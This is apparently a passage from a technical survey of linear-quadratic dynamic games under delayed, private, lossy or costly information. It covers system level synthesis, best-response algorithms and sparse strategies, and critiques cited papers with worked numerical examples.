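A player that can commit to a strategy in advance may want such redundant information. Başar describes a leader that announces the strategy it would choose if it controlled both players, and a response proportional to the follower's deviation from that strategy. If the response is chosen well, the follower does best by complying, and the leader achieves its lowest possible cost. In some dynamic games, the leader can do this with information that arrives one step late, even if it never sees the follower's action directly.

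### Messages in one direction

Some links carry information in only one direction. For example, an upper-level controller in a power network may send reference values to local regulators and receive nothing back. In the 2026 paper by Li and colleagues on delayed and asymmetric information, player 1 knows its own past readings and controls, and player 2 knows those as well as its own. Everything player 1 knows is therefore common information, and only player 2 has private information.

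Let $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ be the two players' estimates of the state. The paper looks for strategies in which both players respond to $\hat x_1$ and player 2 adds a private correction:

$$\begin{pmatrix}u_1\\ \hat u_2\end{pmatrix}=K_1\hat x_1,\qquad u_2=\hat u_2+K_2(\hat x_2-\hat x_1).$$

Player 2 sees both player 1's readings and controls. This combination allowed threats in the previous example, but restricting the strategies to this form excludes them.

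Li and colleagues argue that over long horizons the matrices in the Riccati equations, the gains and the error covariances all converge to steady values if the system satisfies standard stabilisability and detectability conditions. The convergence of the gains is simpler than in most games because the equation for $K_1$ contains only player 1's weights and the equation for $K_2$ only player 2's, so each is an ordinary Riccati equation for a single controller. The equations separate because, as noted earlier, Li and colleagues choose $\hat u_2$ to minimise player 1's cost.

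The claim about the error covariances does not hold in general. Player 1 does not see player 2's private correction, and the paper's filter assumes that the correction's average effect is zero. This assumption holds only until player 1's latest reading arrives. If that reading is higher than expected, player 2 has probably estimated a higher state too and acted on it.

Leaving this out can make the filter unstable. Suppose the state is a single number that triples at every step if nobody acts, and each control adds directly to it. If all cost weights are 1 and player 1's sensor is nearly exact, $K_2$ is about $-2.7$, and the paper's recursion multiplies the gap between the two players' error variances by about seven at every step.

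The numerical example avoids this problem because its state changes slowly without control. It has two state variables and runs for 50 steps. Player 1's sensor measures only the first variable, with an error variance of 0.3, while player 2's measures both, with a variance of 0.01. The Riccati matrices and gains settle, and player 2's estimates stay closer to the true state than player 1's.

### Links that fail or that someone blocks

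Messages can be lost as well as delayed. In the thesis *Control and estimation with limited information*, Moon (2015) studies links that lose messages at random, each with the same probability. Moon treats estimation as a zero-sum game against an adversary who chooses the disturbance and the sensor noise, and finds thresholds for how often sensor readings arrive and for the disturbance attenuation parameter, which sets how much estimation error the design tolerates for disturbances of a given size. When both are above their thresholds, the thesis's measure of estimation error stays bounded on average.

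A simple case without an adversary shows where such thresholds come from. Let the state follow $x(t+1)=1.2x(t)+u(t)+w(t)$ with disturbances of variance 1, and suppose an exact reading arrives with probability $p$ at each step. A reading reduces the error to zero. Otherwise the old error grows by a factor of 1.2 and a new disturbance adds to it, so the long-run average error variance $V$ satisfies

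$$V=(1-p)(1.44V+1).$$

This has a finite positive solution only if $p$ exceeds $1-1/1.44$, or about 31 per cent. A follower in the chain faces no such threshold when it tracks player 1 over a long horizon, because player 1 sees its own position and keeps returning to zero. Even a follower who never hears from player 1 has an error variance of only about $1.17w$. Lost messages are therefore most dangerous when no other player uses the missing information to keep the state stable.

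Moon also considers commands that get lost between the controller and the system. If the link acknowledges each delivery, the controller knows which commands took effect. Without acknowledgements, a command $u$ that arrives with probability $q$ adds $q(1-q)u^2$ to the variance of the controller's estimate of a single-number state. For example, a command of size 4 with an even chance of arriving adds 4. Larger commands make the state harder to estimate, so the estimator and the gain must be designed together, even for a single controller. The thesis derives controllers for both cases, along with conditions on the loss rates under which they work.

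Moon's adversary does not control the links. One who did could do more harm than chance by choosing when to block. In the example with the factor 1.2, suppose half of all readings fail to arrive:

| Which readings fail | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Every second one | 0 and 1 in turn |
| Each with probability ½ | 1.8 on average |
| Ten in a row, then none for ten steps | 85 at the end of the gap |

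A designer therefore has to limit the length of a gap as well as the fraction of readings that an adversary can block. If the adversary decides what to block after seeing the readings, a missing message is informative too. For example, if the adversary blocks only large readings, the receiver can infer from a gap that the state is probably far from zero. The spacecraft described earlier interfere differently, by adding a jamming signal to the opponent's reading and leaving the link open.

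### Noise added for privacy

A player may also deliberately make its messages less accurate. In *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Chiu and Hale let players send noisy reports of their states and of the reference paths they want to follow. A cloud computer combines the reports, computes feedback Nash strategies and sends each player its control.

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from the reports. Take two possible paths for a player whose total distance, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, is at most $b$. For any set of reports, the probability under one path may be at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the probability under the other, plus a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy. Adding independent Gaussian noise to each reported reference value meets this condition if its standard deviation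 is at least

$$\frac{b}{2\epsilon}\Big(q_\delta+\sqrt{q_\delta^2+2\epsilon}\Big),$$

where a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $q_\delta$ with probability $\delta$. For $\epsilon=1$, $\delta=0.01$ and $b=0.4$, this gives about 1. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.1 raises it to about 9.4.

The cloud computes every player's control from the same reports by applying the full-information gains to a common Kalman estimate, so the players do not have to guess one another's estimates. But the equilibrium considers only deviations to rules that use the reports, and a player normally knows more about its own state than the reports contain. In the last step of the chain, if the cloud's estimate of $x_1$ has error variance $s$, player 1 could save $s/4$ on average by using its own exact position.

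The long-run cost of privacy is the change in a player's average cost per step:

$$\Delta J_i=\operatorname{tr}\big(Z_i(\Sigma^--\Sigma^+-W)\big)+\operatorname{tr}(Q_i\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{tr}\big((Q_i+F^\top R_iF)\,\Sigma_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\Sigma^-$ and $\Sigma^+$ are the covariances of the cloud's error before and after each report, $W$ is the covariance of the disturbance, and $\Sigma_{\text{ref}}$ is the covariance of the noise in the references. The matrix $F$ describes how the controls respond to the references. If players add noise only to their references and all weights are positive semidefinite, no player's cost falls.

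Chiu and Hale also prove that a player's cost can fall if $Q_i$ is not positive semidefinite, because some deviations from the reference then reduce that cost. The direct effect $\operatorname{tr}(Q_i\Sigma_{\text{ref}})$ must be negative enough to outweigh a bound on the added control effort. In their two-player example, this effect is $-2$ for player 1, below the theorem's threshold of about $-0.145$. Over 2,000 simulated runs, player 1's average cost falls from $-4.47$ to $-6.45$. When they make the negative weights positive, the average cost rises from 6.03 to 8.04.

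These results provide little evidence about whether hiding information from an opponent is useful. The cost measures player 1's distance from the noisy reference, not from the one it wants to follow. This directly changes the cost by $-2$ in one experiment and $+2$ in the other, which accounts for almost all of the total change. The controls have little effect because each moves the state by only one hundredth of its own size, so a player with no opponents would get nearly the same result. Privacy noise could still help a player by changing how others act, as the two-step game in which player 1 leads player 2 suggests, but testing this would require measuring costs against the true references.

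### Paying for messages and telling the truth

Most of this work fixes in advance who sends what. Wolk (1978), in *Joint Optimization of Information Patterns and Control in Some Linear Quadratic Gaussian Problems*, instead chooses the information pattern and the control laws together, and includes an example in which communication has a cost. But the controllers all share a single criterion, so they agree on which messages are worth sending.

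Selfish players may not agree. In the last step of the chain, suppose only player 1 knows $x_1$, which has mean zero and variance $v$ and is independent of the other positions. The table lists the part of each follower's expected cost that depends on $v$. Player 1's cost is the same in every row.

| Who learns $x_1$ from player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $8v/64$ | 0 | $8v/64$ |
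| Only player 2 | $4v/64$ | $2v/64$ | $6v/64$ |
| Both | $4v/64$ | $v/64$ | $5v/64$ |

Player 1 would not pay to send the message. Player 2 would pay up to $4v/64$ to receive it, but if player 3 does not also receive it, the message reduces the total cost by only $2v/64$. Player 3 would pay up to $2v/64$ to keep player 2 from learning $x_1$, because player 2's response to $x_1$ makes player 2 harder to follow. Once player 2 knows $x_1$, player 3 would pay up to $v/64$ for the same message. So neither the sender's own interest nor the receivers' willingness to pay leads to the messages a planner would choose.

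A player may also have a reason to stay silent. In Başar and Ho's example of two firms, described earlier, a firm that alone will learn the demand level $\alpha$ earns more on average if it decides in advance to keep $\alpha$ private. Once it has learned $\alpha$, however, it may earn more by revealing it. Suppose $\alpha$ has mean 10 and the weights are all 1. If firm 1 learns that $\alpha$ is 9 while firm 2 still expects 10, proving this to firm 2 makes firm 2 produce less and raises firm 1's profit from 6.13 to 6.48. If $\alpha$ is 11, proving it would lower firm 1's profit from 10.13 to 9.68.

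Firm 2 can therefore take silence as a sign of high demand, as long as it knows that firm 1 is informed. It then expects an $\alpha$ above 10, which gives firm 1 a reason to reveal an $\alpha$ of 10 as well. The argument repeats until firm 1 reveals almost everything, even though it would have preferred to commit to silence. The argument is weaker if messages are costly. If sending the proof costs 0.5, firm 1 does not send it when the gain is only 0.35, so silence no longer shows that demand is high.

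If firm 2 cannot check a message, firm 1 may also lie. The delayed-sharing models rule this out by assuming that players exchange their true readings. In the two-step game of Gupta and colleagues, player 2 offsets half of the state it expects, while player 1 would like player 2 to offset all of it. Suppose player 2 had no second reading of its own, and only player 1 knew the state $x$ before player 2's last move. If player 2 believed player 1's report, player 1 would report $2x$ so that player 2 would offset all of $x$.

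Player 2 could halve every report, but player 1 would then report $4x$. No fixed correction works, because player 1 can exaggerate without penalty. When a player signals by moving, as player 2 did in the earlier chain example, the penalty on movement limits the distortion. A coarser message, such as whether $x$ is positive or negative, can still be credible, because player 1 wants player 2 to push in the right direction and has no reason to lie about the sign. If $x$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, player 2 can respond to a truthful report of the sign by moving $0.4\sigma$ towards zero.

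## Computing equilibria under delay and locality limits

Most of the delayed messages considered so far take one step to arrive. In a larger network, information may travel one link per step, and a designer may want distant players to ignore one another. A method from control theory called system level synthesis handles both limits by having each player choose how its actions respond over time to each disturbance, instead of choosing a gain. The player then recovers a controller from these responses.

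### Responses in place of gains

Add a disturbance $w(t)$ to the linear dynamics, and count the initial state as the first disturbance. If all players use linear strategies, the state and the controls are sums of responses to past disturbances:

$$x(t)=\sum_{n\ge1}\Phi_x[n]\,w(t-n),\qquad u_i(t)=\sum_{n\ge1}\Phi_i[n]\,w(t-n).$$

The dynamics link these responses through linear equations:

$$\Phi_x[1]=I,\qquad \Phi_x[n+1]=A\,\Phi_x[n]+\sum_jB_j\,\Phi_j[n].$$

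*System Level Synthesis* (Anderson, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) shows that for any stable responses that satisfy these equations, there is a controller that achieves them. With the responses stacked into large matrices, that controller is $K=\Phi_u\Phi_x^{-1}$. The players' quadratic costs are convex in the responses.

If player $i$ learns of player $j$'s disturbances $d$ steps late, the matching entries of $\Phi_i[1],\dots,\Phi_i[d]$ must be zero. If player $i$ may use only its neighbours' disturbances, the entries for everyone else must be zero at every $n$. Both limits are linear. With fixed gains $K_i$, by contrast, the response is

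$$\Phi_i[n]=K_i\Big(A+\sum_jB_jK_j\Big)^{n-1},$$

so the same limits become polynomial equations in the gains, and the cost is no longer convex.

An older convex description of controllers can include limits on which measurements each controller uses, but only if those limits meet a condition called quadratic invariance. This roughly requires messages to travel faster than the effects of control actions. Anderson and colleagues point out that if every part of the system eventually affects every other, the condition fails for any rule that permanently bars a controller from some measurements.

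In the three-player chain, suppose news travels one link per step, so player 2 learns of player 1's disturbances one step late and player 3 two steps late. The table shows the equilibrium moves after a gust pushes player 1 up by one unit when many steps remain.

| Step after the gust | Player 1 | Player 2, no delay | Player 2, delay | Player 3, no delay | Player 3, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
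| 1 | −0.618 | 0.171 | 0 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.236 | −0.040 | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.090 | −0.056 | −0.015 | −0.025 | 0.024 |

The three zeros are the delay constraints. If player 1's disturbances have variance 1, the delay costs player 2 about 0.038 per step.

A locality limit is stricter than a missing sensor. If player 3 may never respond to player 1's disturbances, it also must not respond when player 2 moves because of one of those disturbances, even though it can see player 2 move. Player 3 therefore has to know which of player 2's movements come from player 2's own disturbances.

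The controller provides this information by working out the disturbances as the game goes on:

$$\hat w(t-1)=x(t)-\sum_{n\ge2}\Phi_x[n]\,\hat w(t-n),\qquad u_i(t)=\sum_{n\ge1}\Phi_i[n]\,\hat w(t-n).$$

The controller subtracts from the state the part caused by earlier disturbances and treats the rest as a new disturbance. If a player's response to a disturbance is zero, the player does not need to know that disturbance, even if the matrix $K$ has no zeros.

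Local control works only if information about disturbances arrives in time. Noh and Han (2026), in *Communication Architecture Co-Design for Distributed Control via System Level Synthesis*, study a single designer whose messages cross $v$ links per step. A disturbance at $j$ can affect the control at $i$ after $n$ steps only if a message can travel from $j$ to $i$ within $\lfloor v(n-1)\rfloor$ links. They prove that the state responses follow the same pattern if and only if messages can cover every direct physical connection within one step. Otherwise, a neighbour's disturbance moves a player's state before the player hears of it.

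A convex problem with locality limits may still have no solution, as *Separable and Localized System Level Synthesis for Large-Scale Systems* (2017) warns. *A System Level Approach to Controller Synthesis* (2016) calls the choice of a feasible limit subtle. The choice depends on how densely the designer places sensors and actuators, and on how fast messages and disturbances travel. For example, a disturbance stays within a region only if something at the edge cancels its effect as it arrives. *On Infinite-horizon System Level Synthesis Problems* (2022) assumes that the limits are feasible.

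### Best responses that go part of the way

Neto, Mulas and Corona (2024), in *SLS-BRD*, apply these responses to infinite-horizon LQ games with disturbances. They allow limits that tie the players' choices together, such as a cap on average prices, and call the solution a generalised feedback Nash equilibrium. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The players start from responses that satisfy all the limits, and announce them.
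2. Each player holds the others' announced responses fixed and finds its own best response. This is a convex problem with the dynamics, the delay and locality zeros, and any limits on states and controls as constraints. These last limits must hold for every disturbance in a bounded set.
3. Each player moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way, from $\Phi_i$ to $(1-\eta)\Phi_i+\eta\,\Phi_i^{\text{best}}$.
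4. The players rebuild their controllers, announce the new responses and return to step 2 until the changes are negligible.

The calculation uses no readings from the game, so the players can repeat it while they play.

In the last step of the chain, we set $\eta=1$ and start with no player responding. The table gives each player's response to a unit disturbance in player 1's position.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
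|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | −½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 3 | −½ | ¼ | ⅛ |

Player 2 overreacts in round 1 because it assumes player 1 will stay where it is, and player 3 makes the corresponding mistake one round later. The third round gives the exact equilibrium.

An infinitely long best response cannot be computed, so Neto and colleagues cut it off after $N$ steps. Requiring $\Phi_x[N]=0$ works only if each player alone can bring the whole state to zero, and even then a small $N$ requires very large controls. They therefore require only that the squared entries of $\Phi_x[N]$ add up to at most $\gamma<1$. If the best responses without the cut-off also meet this limit, no player can reduce its cost by more than a fraction $\gamma$ by changing its response. Their experiments use $\gamma=0.95$, so the guarantee is very weak and rules out only reductions of more than 95%, although the responses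 stayed strictly within the limit after the first few updates.

They also drop the covariance of the disturbances from the problem. This is harmless if there are no delays or the disturbances are independent. But if player 3 learns player 2's disturbance before player 1's and the two are correlated, player 3 should use player 2's to predict player 1's, and the best response then depends on the covariance.

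### Convergence under strong coupling

Suppose that changing everyone's responses by some amount changes the best responses by at most $L$ times as much. If $L<1$, there is one fixed point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most $(1-\eta)+\eta L$. For games without shared limits or delay constraints, Neto and colleagues derive the bound

$$L\le\sqrt{\sum_i\big(1+\kappa_i\big)^2\,\big\|H_{ii}^{-1}H_{i,-i}\big\|^2}.$$

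Here $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of player $i$'s cost in that player's own response, $\kappa_i$ is the condition number of $H_{ii}$, and $H_{i,-i}$ measures how the others' responses shift player $i$'s optimum. Heavier penalties on a player's own effort tend to lower the bound, while more players, unstable dynamics and a larger $N$ tend to raise it.

The bound can be far too conservative. For the last step of the chain it is $\sqrt2$, yet the algorithm reaches the equilibrium in three rounds. But strong coupling can make the algorithm diverge. Suppose two players on a line move once, with the same effort cost as in the chain, and each aims for a multiple of the other's final position. Every game in the table has a unique equilibrium.

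| Multiples for players 1 and 2 | Error factor per round, full steps | Error factor per round, half steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 and −3 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

A factor above 1 means divergence. Smaller steps help when the players' reactions oppose each other, because the errors then rotate and partly cancel. When the reactions reinforce each other, smaller steps only slow the divergence.

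### What the best response holds fixed

In step 2, player $i$ holds the other players' responses to disturbances fixed, not their gains. If player 1 departs from its policy during the game, the others' controllers treat the unexplained change in the state as a disturbance and react to it. The best-response calculation leaves out this reaction. A fixed point is therefore an open-loop equilibrium that feedback controllers implement and adjust after each disturbance. It generally differs from the feedback Nash equilibrium defined earlier, where the other players' strategies stay fixed.

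Neto and colleagues' definition holds the rivals' plans of action fixed. In the earlier two-step game, where both players start at 14, the fixed point is for both to stay there. The recovered controller makes player 2 close half of any gap in the last step. Player 1 can exploit this by moving down 5.6 in the first step, which cuts its cost from 196 to 176.4.

The difference between the fixed point and the feedback equilibrium may be small. In the earlier infinite-horizon game, where two players share one state, each player's gain is about $-0.055$ in the feedback equilibrium and $-0.066$ at the fixed point. Each player's total loss from $x=10$ is 2.9 at the fixed point instead of 3.1, because neither relies on the other to make up for its own lack of effort. A player that deviated alone from the fixed point could reduce its loss by just under 2 per cent. In the chain, as noted earlier, the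 two equilibria coincide.

### Two experiments with fully observed states

In the first experiment, three players stabilise a line of 14 nodes. Each controls two nodes, so eight nodes have no actuator. Neighbouring nodes affect each other with a strength of 0.2, and without control the disturbances grow by up to about 7 per cent per step. Information travels one node per step, $N$ is 50 and $\eta$ is ½. The players came close to the fixed point after 260 updates with effort weights of (10, 40, 10), 420 with (2, 8, 2) and 510 with (0.4, 1.6, 0.4).

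In the second experiment, four firms change their prices to keep demand steady, with no delays. A shared cap keeps the average price change within 0.5 of zero. With $N=16$ and $\eta=\frac14$, the updates became negligible after 828 rounds, or about 200 days of simulated trading. Progress slowed around round 15, when the cap began to bind. Different starting policies led to different fixed points, and in some tests firm 1 seemed to do worse than if no firm had changed its prices.

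Neither experiment involves much conflict. In the first, all players put the same cost on the state, so the equilibrium minimises a single shared objective. The market also has such an objective, although Neto and colleagues say it does not. Every firm penalises the same sum of squared demand changes, so dividing each firm's cost by its weight on that sum gives a shared objective.

The shared objective also explains why the market calculation converges even though $L$ cannot be below 1 when there are several fixed points. With four firms and $\eta=\frac14$, each new set of responses is the average of four sets in which only one firm has switched. Each of those sets respects the cap and is no worse for the shared objective. Because the problem is convex, so is their average.

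### Games with a public signal

*A system-level approach to generalized feedback Nash equilibrium seeking* (2025), by the same three authors, extends the approach to partly hidden states. The players' controllers act on the public signal $y=Cx+D_ww$. Four sets of responses now describe how process disturbances and measurement noise each affect the state and the controls. These responses satisfy a second set of linear equations as well as the dynamics, so delays remain linear constraints.

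The signal is public, so players who receive it without delay have the same readings. They have no reason to guess one another's estimates, so the regress of beliefs about beliefs does not arise. With delays, the players' information differs for a while, but every reading reaches everyone after a limited number of steps.

The algorithm changes too. Each player takes a small step that lowers its own cost, and a coordinator then replaces the proposals with the nearest set of responses that satisfies all the constraints. Let $F$ collect the gradients of the players' costs, each with respect to that player's own responses. The method converges to a unique solution if, for some $M>0$,

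$$\langle F(a)-F(b),\,a-b\rangle\ge M\|a-b\|^2,\qquad \|F(a)-F(b)\|\le L_F\|a-b\|,$$

for all $a$ and $b$, and the step size $\eta$ is below $2M/L_F^2$. Each update then multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $\sqrt{1-\eta(2M-\eta L_F^2)}$.

Convexity of each player's cost in its own responses does not guarantee that the inner product is never negative, although the paper argues that it does. The two players who each aim for three times the other's position have convex costs, but the matrix of $F$ has rows $(2,-3)$ and $(-3,2)$ and an eigenvalue of $-1$, so the steps lead away from the equilibrium. The paper also defines the equilibrium with the rivals' controllers fixed but computes one with their responses fixed. It treats the two as equivalent, but they can differ, as in the shared-state game above.

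In the experiment, nine players stabilise a three-by-three power grid. Each tries to keep the phase and frequency of its own node steady by applying a load, but sensors measure only the phases, with an error of standard deviation 0.1. Actions and messages each take one step. The responses must end after 16 steps, and each limit on the power lines must hold with probability 0.975.

Here $M$ is positive, at 0.0002, so the convergence result applies. It guarantees only that the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.99995 per update, which would remove about 39 per cent of the initial distance in 10,000 updates. The calculation converged almost 100 times faster than this and stopped after about 10,000 updates, or 320,000 time steps. Over the first 3,600 steps, all lines were within their limits about 97 per cent of the time, whereas without control, lines exceeded their limits most of the time. But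 the control actions were large, because the players had to remove each disturbance completely within 16 steps.

### Computing a strategy and running it

To run its controller, each player needs only the disturbances or readings that its responses use, at the permitted delay. Computing the controllers requires much more information. In *SLS-BRD*, every player must know the dynamics and all its rivals' current responses. On the 14-node line, each player's responses contain up to about 1,400 numbers, which the player must announce again after every update. The players don't need to know one another's cost functions, which they would need to solve the coupled Riccati equations.

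With a coordinator, each player needs to know only its own cost, the dynamics and the combined response of the state. The coordinator must know every player's constraints and choose the step size. In both methods, information about policies has to reach the whole network during the computation, even if the resulting controllers exchange only local messages.

The players must also announce their responses truthfully. In the two-step game, suppose player 1 announces that it will go straight to the origin and stay there. Player 2 plans accordingly and moves from 14 to 5.6. Player 1 instead stays at 14. Player 2 notices this before its second move and turns back, ending at 9.8. Player 1's cost is 63.7, compared with 196 if it had been honest.

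### If the signal becomes private

Now suppose each player keeps its readings to itself. Its controller must then have zeros for every reading it never receives. In terms of the responses, the controller is

$$K=\Phi_{uy}-\Phi_{ux}\,\Phi_{xx}^{-1}\,\Phi_{xy},$$

where the subscripts $x$ and $y$ in second place stand for process disturbances and measurement noise. Zeros in $K$ are not linear constraints on these four matrices.

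Putting the zeros in $\Phi_{uy}$ instead would impose the wrong limit. Suppose only player 2 in the chain gets a noisy reading of $x_1$. An error in the reading changes player 2's move, and player 3 reacts when it sees player 2's new position. Player 3's response to the error is therefore nonzero, even though player 3 never received the reading. Setting that entry to zero would rule out a reaction player 3 can make, while leaving it free would allow solutions in which player 3 uses player 2's reading directly.

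A player could instead hold its rivals' controllers fixed and solve an ordinary single-controller problem using its own readings, as in the best-response procedure of Guan, Shames and Summers. This keeps the information private and accounts for the rivals' reactions, but the ever-growing estimates described earlier return.

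## Sparse strategies and sparse sensing

In system level synthesis, the designer decides beforehand which players may respond to which. Liu and colleagues published a method in October 2024, revised in April 2025, that makes this choice while computing the gains. It works backwards in time as usual but adds a penalty whenever a player uses another player's state, so only dependencies that are worth the penalty remain.

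### A penalty on other players' states

Instead of solving the players' optimality conditions, $SP=Y$, exactly at each backward step, the method chooses gains $\hat P$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|S\hat P-Y\|_F^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\lambda\,\|\hat P_{ij}\|_F .$$

Here $\hat P_{ij}$ is the block that gives player $i$'s response to player $j$'s state, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A player's response to its own state is not penalized. With $\lambda=0$ the result is the feedback Nash equilibrium. The method then computes the value matrices for $\hat P$ and moves one step back, so the sparsity at each step depends on the sparsity at later steps.

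Statisticians call this problem a group lasso. It removes whole blocks because the norm has a kink at zero. A squared penalty costs almost nothing near zero, so it makes a block smaller without removing it. The norm costs $\lambda$ per unit however small the block is. A block therefore stays at zero if moving it away from zero would improve the fit too slowly, which is the case when

$$\big\|\big[S^\top(Y-S\hat P)\big]_{ij}\big\|_F\le\lambda .$$

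The norm covers the whole block, so robot 2 drops robot 3's position and velocity together. If each entry had its own penalty, robot 2 might keep a single velocity, and robot 3 would still have to send a message at every step.

Each step is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Penalising the gains for the whole game at once would be harder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Policies with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies in Dynamic Games*, the first version of the paper, that this problem is not convex even for a single controller, and that gradient methods may fail to converge in LQ games with several players.

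### The penalised chain

In the last step of the three-player chain, the first column of $P$ contains the responses to $x_1$. Write these as $u_i=-p_ix_1$. Without a penalty, $p_1=\frac12$, $p_2=-\frac14$ and $p_3=-\frac18$. With a penalty, the three numbers minimise

$$\tfrac12\Big[(2p_1-1)^2+(2p_2-p_1+1)^2+(2p_3-p_2)^2\Big]+\lambda\big(|p_2|+|p_3|\big).$$

As long as $p_2$ and $p_3$ are both negative, setting the derivatives to zero gives

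$$p_1=\tfrac12+\tfrac{3}{16}\lambda,\qquad p_2=-\tfrac14+\tfrac{15}{32}\lambda,\qquad p_3=-\tfrac18+\tfrac{31}{64}\lambda .$$

Player 3 stops using $x_1$ when $\lambda$ reaches $\frac{8}{31}$, or about 0.26. Above that penalty $p_3$ stays at zero, and the other two derivatives give $p_2=(5\lambda-4)/21$ and $p_1=(3+2p_2)/5$. Player 2 therefore stops using $x_1$ at $\lambda=0.8$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Player 1's response to $x_1$ | Player 2's | Player 3's |
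|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | −0.519 | 0.203 | 0.077 |
| 8/31 | −0.548 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.571 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 0.8 or more | −0.600 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1's own gain rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although it carries no penalty and player 1 cares about nobody else. It rises because $p_1$ also appears in player 2's row. Once $p_2$ is zero, that row has an error of $1-p_1$, which a larger $p_1$ reduces. Least squares balances this error against the error $2p_1-1$ in player 1's row. The balance is at $p_1=0.6$, where $2(2p_1-1)=1-p_1=0.4$. Player 1 now does too much because player 2 no longer reacts, and player 1's cost rises by 4 per cent, from $0.25x_1^2$ to $0.26x_1^2$.

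Liu and colleagues found the same bias in the three-robot formation, where robot 1's cost rose by up to 0.35 per cent. They explain that $(S^\top S)^{-1}$ generally has no zero entries, so penalties on the followers' responses to robot 1 also change robot 1's response to itself. They made no correction because the effect was small.

The bias can be much larger, because it depends on the units of each player's cost. Multiplying player 2's cost by ten doesn't change any player's best action, but it makes player 2's row of $S$ and $Y$ ten times larger. If the penalty is then high enough for players 2 and 3 to ignore $x_1$, player 1's gain becomes 0.98 and that player's cost almost doubles. One could avoid this by using the penalty only to choose which gains are zero, and then recomputing the remaining gains from each player's own row. In the chain, this returns player 1's gain to ½.

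The second column behaves similarly. Player 3 stops using $x_2$ at $\lambda=0.8$, where player 2's own gain has risen to 0.6. Player 3's own gain stays at ½ because nobody follows player 3. At $\lambda=0.8$ each player uses only its own position. From positions 4, 1 and 0, player 2 moves by $-0.6$ at a cost of 0.90, but moving by 0.3 would cost only 0.09. With exact information, such sparse strategies can be far from an equilibrium.

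### The error bound and the convergence theorem

The bound on the change in the gains at a single step, described earlier, follows from the optimality conditions. The penalised solution is

$$\hat P=P-\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}(S^\top S)^{-1}\Theta_{ij},$$

where each $\Theta_{ij}$ has a norm of at most 1. Multiplying by $(S^\top S)^{-1}$ can enlarge a matrix by a factor of at most $1/\sigma_{\min}(S)^2$, so the total change is at most the sum of the penalties times that factor.

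The chain has six penalised blocks, and $\sigma_{\min}(S)^2$ is about 1.86. At $\lambda=\frac{8}{31}$ the bound is 0.83, but the gains change by only 0.20. At $\lambda=0.8$ the bound is 2.6 and the change is 0.40. The whole equilibrium gain matrix has a norm of only 0.94, so the bound is not very informative at penalties that remove blocks.

The convergence theorem mentioned earlier covers many steps. It assumes that the costs and dynamics do not change over time, that $S$ is always invertible in the original game, and that the recursion without a penalty has a locally asymptotically stable steady state $Z^*$.

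If the final value matrices are close enough to $Z^*$ and the penalty changes the gains only slightly, the value matrices $\hat Z_t$ of the sparse strategies satisfy

$$\|\hat Z_t-Z^*\|_F\le\beta\big(\|\hat Z_{T+1}-Z^*\|_F,\;T-t\big)+\rho(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change that the penalty makes to the gains at any one step. The function $\beta$ shrinks to zero as the recursion moves away from the end of the game, and $\rho$ is zero when $\Delta$ is zero and increases with it. The effect of the final costs therefore fades, and the penalty's effect does not build up without limit. The theorem does not say how small the penalty must be.

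In the formation game, the recursion also converged at $\lambda=15$, which removes all dependence between robots. Liu and colleagues conjecture that large penalties make the recursion more stable by separating the players, but they have no proof.

### Navigation and formation experiments

In the navigation game, four vehicles drive to their own goals over 150 steps and incur a cost if they come within half a metre of one another. The game is not linear-quadratic (LQ), so the method solves a series of LQ approximations, each with the penalty. Halfway through one run, vehicle 2 had just passed vehicle 1, and neither used the other's state any longer. Both also ignored vehicle 4, which was further away.

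Liu and colleagues also ran the game with eight vehicles. No vehicles collided at any penalty level, and the costs changed only modestly. A higher penalty usually gave sparser strategies, but not at every step. Such games can have several local equilibria, and different penalties led the vehicles to pass one another in different orders. There is no convergence proof for games that are not linear-quadratic.

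The formation experiment tests whether sparse strategies also help when the robots see one another's states with errors. Liu and colleagues made 500,000 comparisons between the full equilibrium gains and the sparse ones, using 50 noise levels, 100 penalties and 100 random starting positions. The sparse strategies did better for robots 2 and 3 in about 82 per cent of trials and lowered their costs by up to 77 per cent.

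The 82 per cent figure depends on the noise levels chosen. The error variance ran from zero to 2,000 square metres, and above about 500 every penalty improved on the full gains. If the levels were evenly spaced, almost three quarters of the trials used variances above that level. A variance of 500 means a typical error of 22 metres, more than five times the width of the triangle the robots are trying to form.

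Too high a penalty also made performance worse. At a variance of 520, a penalty of 5 worked best among those illustrated. With a penalty of 15, robots 2 and 3 ignored the other robots and followed smooth paths that were smaller than robot 1's.

### How much a filter would achieve

The baseline in this experiment applies the full gains to the noisy readings. A robot would normally filter its readings first. The last step of the chain shows how much difference this can make. Suppose $x_1$ has mean zero and variance $v$, and player 3 reads it with an independent error of variance $s$. As shown earlier, player 3 loses $s/64$ on average if it applies its full gain to the reading, and $v/64$ if it ignores the reading.

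Player 3 can instead multiply the reading by $v/(v+s)$, which gives its best estimate of $x_1$, and apply the full gain to this estimate. It then loses

$$\frac{1}{64}\cdot\frac{vs}{v+s},$$

which is less than either $s/64$ or $v/64$. The table gives these losses in units of $v/64$. The last column assumes that player 1 stands still while player 3 takes 100 readings before the last step.

| Noise variance $s$ | Full gain on one raw reading | Ignoring $x_1$ | Full gain on the estimate from one reading | Full gain on the estimate from 100 readings |
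|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1v$ | 0.10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| $v$ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
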